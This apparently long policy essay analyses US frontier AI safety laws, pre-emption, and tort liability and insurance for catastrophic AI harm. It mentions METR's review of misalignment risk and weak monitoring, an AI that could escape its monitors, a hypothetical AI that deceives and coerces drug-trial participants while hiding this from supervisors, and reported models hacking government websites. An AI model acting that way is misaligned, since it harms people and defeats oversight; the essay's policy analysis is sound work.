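Suppose a developer has finished a model that would make it easier to build a biological weapon. The developer's experts put the chance that somebody uses the model to kill 10,000 people at 1 per cent a year. On average that is 100 deaths a year, or a loss of $1.14 billion if each life is valued at $11.4 million. The chance of at least one such attack within ten years is about 10 per cent.

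SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider whether the risk was unreasonable. Under the Hand formula, it fairly clearly was if a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the danger, because the safeguard would prevent an average loss of $570 million. Releasing the model without it would have been unlawful, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to prevent the release.

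SB 53 also covers this model, but with a different result. The risk is foreseeable because the developer's own experts have described it. It is also almost certainly material. SB 53 doesn't define "material", but the Supreme Court has interpreted the word in securities law, where companies must tell investors about material events. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), it held that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. If Californian judges read SB 53 this way, a 1 per cent yearly chance of 10,000 deaths would be well above any sensible threshold. The developer must therefore assess the risk as its framework requires and publish a summary. It may then release the model unless its framework forbids it.

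Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome depends on how a judge reads "imminent". A risk of 1 per cent a year is roughly 1 in 36,000 on any given day, and it is no higher tomorrow than in five years. A judge who required the attack to be "certainly impending", as the Supreme Court did for standing in *Clapper*, would refuse to block the model's release. The same judge could act once a group was preparing an attack, but blocking the release would then achieve nothing if the developer had already published the weights for anyone to copy.

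"Imminent" has a broader meaning in environmental law. A federal hazardous waste statute lets people sue over an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In Meghrig v. KFC Western (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must be present now, although its effects may come later. A dangerous model would meet that test as soon as the developer released it. Anthropic's draft may define the term, but nobody has published the full text. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, rightly expects such definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline numbers.

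The table changes the facts to show what each word excludes.

| The danger | Foreseeable? | Material? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, found in tests | Yes | Almost certainly | Only on the generous reading |
| 1% a year, but nobody has tested for it | Open to dispute | Almost certainly | Only on the generous reading |
| One in a million a year, found in tests | Yes | Doubtful, at one death a century on average | Probably not |
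| A group is about to use the model in an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a law covers only "foreseeable" risks, a developer may benefit from not looking for them, as TEPCO might have if it had never asked for the tsunami calculation. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, although they choose the tests. Under the word "material", a judge can weigh a low probability against a large loss, but "imminent", read strictly, prevents this because it makes the timing of the harm decisive, however many people might die. All the American texts set a number for the size of the disaster but not for its probability, so judges would have to supply one.

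### What disclosure achieves

Disclosure laws address the problem that developers know far more about their models than any government does. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. A legal duty stops a company from withholding its results when they get worse, and it creates a record. A duty to report an AI model's dangerous test results is also much less burdensome than a ban, like the reporting duty that Justice Kusano favoured in the Fukushima case.

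Its weakness is that it depends on somebody being able to check what the developer reports and act on it. The best recent evidence on checking comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

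METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

A reassuring test result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer's methods give a low-risk finding for 95 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, that finding reduces the chance of danger only to about 17 per cent. If they give it for only 5 per cent of dangerous models, it reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. Under a law that merely requires the developer to publish its finding, the developer would comply equally in both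 cases.

METR's reason for agreeing is also temporary. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that conclusion has to be checked again for each more capable model. An annual audit, as in Illinois, could miss several releases. The Illinois auditor will also mainly check whether the company has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a company could pass while relying on the kind of test METR criticised.

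Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its monitors could help someone repeat it. But a redacted document may give outsiders too favourable a picture even if everything left in it is accurate. Illinois handles this better than California by giving the auditor the unredacted versions.

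The review led to no legal consequence, and probably could not have. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements only if they were unreasonable or made in bad faith. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to alert Commerce when they found an imminent risk. Finding only that a developer's methods could not rule out danger would not trigger that duty.

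### Whether governments should be able to block a model

The strongest reason to let the government block a release is that some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no court can recall every copy. A fine afterwards does little good if the company cannot pay for the harm, and a $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company that expected to earn hundreds of millions from an early release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that private evaluators might one day do most of the testing, but insists that the government must always be able to act when those evaluators fail.

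Opponents answer that the evidence is too weak to justify such a power. Suppose the 1 per cent model is worth $2 billion a year to its users, and a three-month delay would allow the developer to add a safeguard that removes nine-tenths of the danger. The delay costs $500 million and prevents an average loss of about $1 billion a year, so it is worthwhile. But if the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, the delay prevents an average loss of only about $10 million a year and would take almost 50 years to pay for itself. Evaluators might easily disagree by that much, since nobody has observed such an attack. Some of the harm from a mistaken ban would fall on patients who would never know that they had missed out on drugs developed with the model.

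Even the choice of which models to regulate depends on weak evidence. Training computation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to achieve the same result, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, putting an equally dangerous model far below the American threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The legislators conceded that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future.

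A further objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Anthropic's draft also lets developers pay their evaluators, provided that payment doesn't depend on the results. That rule prevents obvious bribes, but a developer could still hire whichever evaluator was most lenient last year. The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. Capture is a weaker objection to the state laws' threshold, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from the heavier duties.

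These objections justify limits on a blocking power. One good limit in Anthropic's draft is the need to go before an independent judge, which makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. Making Commerce the only agency that can go to court is harder to defend, because nobody else could act if its officials were slow or too close to the industry. If judges read the imminence requirement strictly, the power would also be useless against most of the dangers it is meant for.

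A better rule would require a lower probability of harm when the possible loss is larger, as German judges did for nuclear plants. It would also require less evidence for a short pause than for a ban. A judge could then order three months of independent testing for the 1 per cent model without first deciding whether the true probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The testing might narrow that range, and the public would lose a few months' benefit if the model turned out to be safe.

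### How pre-emption could remove state duties

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. This is called pre-emption. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which prevents stricter state rules. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California likewise bars its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

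Only Congress can directly remove state AI laws, but President Trump tried to discourage them through an executive order in December 2025. The order threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, it led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to withdraw or narrow legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

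The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed such a bar in early 2027 and it covered the Illinois law, the audits due to begin there in 2028 would be delayed until early 2030. Developers would still have federal duties in the meantime, but these would expire after three years, and states could not fill any gaps before then. The Senate draft would also override state laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them.

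Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that one large state should not decide policy for the whole country. For now, this argument is less persuasive in practice than in theory. The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the start of a national standard built by the states, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). California and New York can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, so Congress could reduce duplication without pre-empting state law. The argument would be stronger if other states passed laws that conflicted with these.

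Whether pre-emption is a good exchange depends on what Congress offers in return. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposes the Great American AI Act as drafted, but would consider a similar bill an excellent first step if it pre-empted fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow pre-emption only if the federal law met a list of minimum conditions, and, sensibly, only for the specific tasks that Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. A federal power to block dangerous models would be worth more than another state's disclosure rule. But if judges could use that power only when a disaster was about to happen, it might never be used in time, and Congress would have given up state duties that apply every day to get it.

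## Suing AI developers: damages and insurance for uninsurable harm

California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer that breaks their frontier AI laws, but anyone injured by an AI system still has to rely on ordinary tort law. The Trump administration wants tort law to play a larger part. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But lawyers have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) causes damage.

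In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) also prefers liability but finds two gaps in American law. A victim usually has to prove that the developer neglected a reasonable precaution, and the worst harms would leave nobody able to sue or pay. He would close these gaps with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

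### What a victim has to prove

Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe, so a victim who sues for negligence may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take. Courts also examine only part of what a defendant did. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether someone travelling alone needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court might blame a developer for skipping a test that its competitors run, but probably not for releasing the model at all. Johnson took a broader view when he treated leaving the collider switched off as a precaution under the Hand formula, but no court has heard that case.

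Product liability is called strict, but only for some defects is the maker liable regardless of fault. If one car in a million leaves the factory with a faulty brake, the maker pays however good its inspections are. But every copy of an AI model is the same, so a victim would more likely claim that the design was defective. She would then usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her injury, which is nearly as hard as proving negligence. Judges must also decide whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes.

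Weil would rely on the rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk that care cannot remove. Weil thinks this describes training or deploying a system with unpredictable abilities and goals that its makers cannot control. Using AI is no longer uncommon, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the rule fits them better than their customers. Judges could extend the rule to AI without new legislation, though Weil doubts they will until somebody persuades them that the danger is real.

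### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Weil believes the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He would make companies pay in advance for possible catastrophes that exceed what they and their insurers can cover, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that resemble those catastrophes.

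He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Nobody wanted the system to do this, and a more ambitious system with the same fault might have done far worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

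This award charges the developer for the whole risk only if such an accident was certain to happen and to end in a successful lawsuit. If the chance was 10 per cent, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay only $200 million. The award must therefore be larger when the smaller accident is less likely. Weil would also increase it if measures against the smaller accident would have reduced the catastrophic risk as well. A simplified version of his formula is

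award = w × p × L ÷ q.

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the chance that the smaller accident occurs and leads to a successful claim. The weight w is the share of the catastrophic risk that the court assigns to this kind of accident. If the weights for all kinds of accident add up to one, the developer's expected payment is p × L.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion and the expected loss is $80 billion. If only one kind of smaller accident is related to this danger, and it has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the award for that accident must be $800 billion to make the developer's expected liability equal the expected loss. A developer that could pay this would spend $20 billion on a six-month delay that halved both chances, because the delay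 would reduce its expected liability by $40 billion.

### Could a court award $800 billion?

Punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, which are harder to prove than negligence. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that courts should instead use these damages to make up for cases in which injurers escape being sued. Courts did not adopt their rule, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his either.

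The Constitution is a greater obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process. The drug trial's victims lost $10 million, so they could receive $90 million in punitive damages at nine times that sum. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the developer would expect to pay $9 million, about 0.01 per cent of the $80 billion risk.

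In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. Almost everyone the AI catastrophe would kill is in that group. If the jury counted only the danger to the 100 participants, the formula would give $10,000 in total.

Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, and the leading opinion considered how much the defendant's scheme might have cost its victim. He also suggests that a statute could warn developers in advance, which would answer the objection that they lacked fair notice. But a statute cannot remove the constitutional rule about strangers to the case. A legislature might do better to impose a civil penalty, payable to the state, although the Constitution also forbids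 excessive fines.

Even a lawful award may be too large to collect. The table assumes that the developer can pay at most $100 billion and that the smaller accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected loss | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $8 billion | $800 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
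| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $800 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $10 billion |

The formula works as intended up to a risk of 1 in 8 million. Above that level, this developer pays nothing more for extra danger, and the $20 billion delay would save it only $5 billion. Weil designed the award for companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe, but those companies could not pay the award for the most dangerous models either.

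Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with developers that underestimate the danger or don't care about it. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover. To release the model, the developer would have to persuade an insurer, or investors willing to put up the money, that it was safe enough. But $800 billion is 80 times the largest policy Weil thinks is available. He accepts that developers who can't get cover can't deploy their systems, so for the gravest risks the requirement amounts to a ban. California and New York also forbid insurance against punitive damages, and their legislators would have to change that rule before insurers could cover this kind of award.

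### Warning accidents and noisy juries

Weil's plan depends on developers expecting that a dangerous system will probably cause a smaller accident first. If a developer reduces the chance of that accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without making the catastrophe less likely, the formula requires the award to rise from $800 billion to $8 trillion. If juries don't notice the change and keep awarding $800 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. The developer then has a strong reason to fix the failures people sue over without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

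Weil admits that this worries him. He uses the weight w to limit the problem by concentrating damages on accidents that are hard to prevent without also making the catastrophe less likely. He adds that no accident needs to happen, because the expectation of an award makes developers careful. If a danger is unlikely to produce near misses, he would use other policies.

Some warning accidents have already occurred. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), developers have disclosed several cases in which their frontier models hacked into other systems, including government websites. These incidents make Weil's assumption more plausible, at least for agents that break into computers. They are weaker evidence for models that help someone make a biological weapon, because such a model might do no harm until the attack.

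The jury must also estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If one expert testifies that the chance was one in a million and another says one in a billion, the award is either $800 billion or $800 million, depending on which expert the jury believes. Weil thinks that such errors matter little if juries are right on average. They may not be, since students in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment judged the same precaution much more favourably once a flood had occurred. Bankruptcy also prevents errors from averaging out. If the correct award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion, a developer with $100 billion pays only $60 billion on average.

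The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of danger signs in an accident. Weil considers Hanson's list of signs arbitrary, but would welcome a formula whose terms a jury could estimate more easily than those in his own formula.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would make developers much safer. Accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the connection inconsistently. Developers might then find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. In the example, a developer able to pay the full award would save $8 billion by spending $1 billion on lawyers who reduced its chance of losing by a tenth.

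Weil answers that regulators need the same estimate of risk to decide how strict to be, and have to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a fair point against critics who expect more precision from a jury than from an agency. But unlike a jury, which has to name a sum, an agency can order more testing before it settles on a figure.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil was replying to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. As he summarises their view, tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government has proper regulation in place. They thought tort law could not deal adequately with very large harms, that judges would develop it too slowly, and that strict liability might discourage innovation. Irrational developers might also carry on despite the legal risk.

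Weil agrees that judges would be too slow, and wants legislators to announce the rules in advance. He would rely on insurers to deal with irrational developers. He argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when a project's risks exceed its expected benefits. If AI research also brings benefits that its developers can't charge for, the government can subsidise those benefits directly, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people for free.

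His best argument is that a company that must pay for its failures has a reason to look for better safety methods. Regulators are good at making companies adopt established practices, but nobody has established a practice that makes every capable AI system safe. He rejects Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law, as a model because engineers already know how to run a reactor safely, so a ceiling on liability does less damage in nuclear power than it would in AI.

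This argument is convincing unless the developer cannot pay. In that case more liability adds little to the incentive, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung are more persuasive. Weil accepts several other limits. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a system that injures people, no court would make Meta pay. Direct rules on publishing models may therefore be necessary. Damages are also a poor remedy for election disinformation, and a company may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a foreign government.

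The two sides are closer than the title of Weil's article suggests. He calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation, and a rule that forbids releasing a model without enough insurance is a kind of licence. They still disagree, largely about whether an insurer or a government agency should decide that a model is safe enough to release.

### The government as insurer of last resort

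Trout would make the government the insurer for harms that private companies cannot cover. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. For a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $80 billion. That is a tenth of the award under Weil's formula, because the developer would pay the fee every time but the award only one time in ten. The fee does not depend on a warning accident, a lawsuit or a jury.

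The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 20 per cent of experts to choose "more than one in a million" and 30 per cent did, those experts would earn a bonus. People tend to give a higher estimate of how common an opinion is when they hold it themselves, so an honest answer is the most likely to earn the bonus. A developer that wants a low fee still has a reason to lie, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its own fee.

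The money could pay for safety research that every developer can use. For each project, the government would add the square roots of the companies' contributions, square the sum, and pay the difference between that amount and what the companies gave. A project with $100 million from one developer would get no extra money. If four developers gave $25 million each, the project would receive $400 million in total, because (4 × √25)² = 400.

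This scheme would give developers a clearer price than occasional lawsuits do, provided the price reflects what each developer does. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output, which gave owners no reason to take more care. But Trout's sample survey question is about how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computation would be, and the answer would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one. To avoid this fault, the survey would have to cover particular developers and their precautions.

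Experts can also be honest and wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Trout concedes that both the survey method and the research fund need more testing. After a true catastrophe, the government might be no more able to pay than the developer. The fees, like a tax, are therefore useful mainly for changing what developers do beforehand.

### When insurance makes accidents less likely

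*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when private insurers reduce accidents despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect companies, reward precautions and refuse cover. But they can fail if they charge too little in order to win customers, or accept paperwork as proof of safety.

Trout expects insurance to help most where companies have too little reason to be careful without it. A company that sells a faulty chatbot may lose customers, but it gets no such warning about a rare disaster that kills strangers. Frontier developers also compete for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. For insurance to help, the insurer must also know the risk well enough to reward real precautions.

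Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), would cover the few leading developers. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, because a captive adds no independent judgment and leaves the risk with the developer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from more AI insurance, though according to the article the company did not fund the research. The proposal would give a single insurer great power over an industry, with no competitor to offer a different assessment if it misjudged a danger.

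Insurers have so far been moving away from covering AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks more broadly. Ordinary insurance relies on customers having accidents at different times, whereas one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

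The newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.04% of the $800 billion award. The exclusions suggest that Weil's insurance requirement would at first keep many models off the market, unless the government set the required sum low or provided some of the cover itself. They don't show that insurers could never cover frontier AI, since nuclear insurers also needed special arrangements.

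### Bills for and against liability

Several members of Congress want to make AI developers easier to sue. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). It would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn users (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section*). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require developers and the businesses that deploy their systems to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

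The hacking incidents led to two further proposals in autumn 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to Roll Call, his plan would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

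Recklessness is a demanding standard, which Weil explains as behaviour that even an ordinarily unreasonable person would avoid. A developer would not be reckless if it made a common mistake, or if it took every known precaution with a system nobody could control. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to adopt strict liability instead. He also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test that legislators wrote for human criminals.

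Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Weil is most concerned about third parties because they never agreed to use the system and its price does not reflect their losses. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, also on 7 October.

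Weil warns that even a good federal safety law could accidentally weaken liability, because judges sometimes decide that a federal scheme replaces state tort claims. He wants any such law to include a clause that preserves those claims.

Other bills would protect developers from liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding them from many claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using AI, if the developers published certain documents. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further by covering catastrophes. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* summary.

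The bill's liability shield would start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). If courts awarded $10 million per death, a negligent developer whose model killed 99 people could owe $990 million, while one whose model killed 100 would owe nothing. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

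Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous. The bill would shield developers from liability for the losses that society most needs them to prevent, whereas a shield for ordinary accidents might at least encourage useful products. The bill went back to a committee in May 2026, and Illinois enacted its audit law two months later.

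### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have kept negligence as the basis for claims but let judges presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused what its system did. Governments and legislators could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

A revised Product Liability Directive will nevertheless help some victims. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Judges can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules deal with part of Weil's first gap, because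 an injured person will seldom understand how a model works.

The directive does little about his second gap. It removes the cap that some countries had placed on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries, but victims still can't collect more than the developer can pay. It provides no punitive damages. It also protects only individuals, so a bank whose systems an AI agent had shut down could not use it. In most countries, a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, which even their makers do not fully understand.

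### Asking a court to halt development

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a lawsuit to halt AI development because of catastrophic risk. In an American federal court, the plaintiff in such a suit would face most of the obstacles that defeated the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider. A court that read *Clapper* strictly would find that she lacked standing, and one that read *Winter* strictly would refuse to order a stop to development before the trial.

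She would have better evidence than Wagner. CERN insisted its experiment carried no risk, whereas California requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Models have already broken into computers without permission, so part of the danger is already familiar, like the landslide in *Harris Stanley*. She might also sue in state court, which does not have to follow federal rules on standing.

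The developer would reply that its competitors, some of them abroad, would continue even if it stopped. A judge could stop the Large Hadron Collider because there is only one, but an order against one AI company might just change which company built the dangerous model. The plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge a particular practice, such as letting an agent with a record of break-ins run unsupervised on the open internet. The likely victims of that practice are easier to identify, and the precaution is much less burdensome than giving up AI research.
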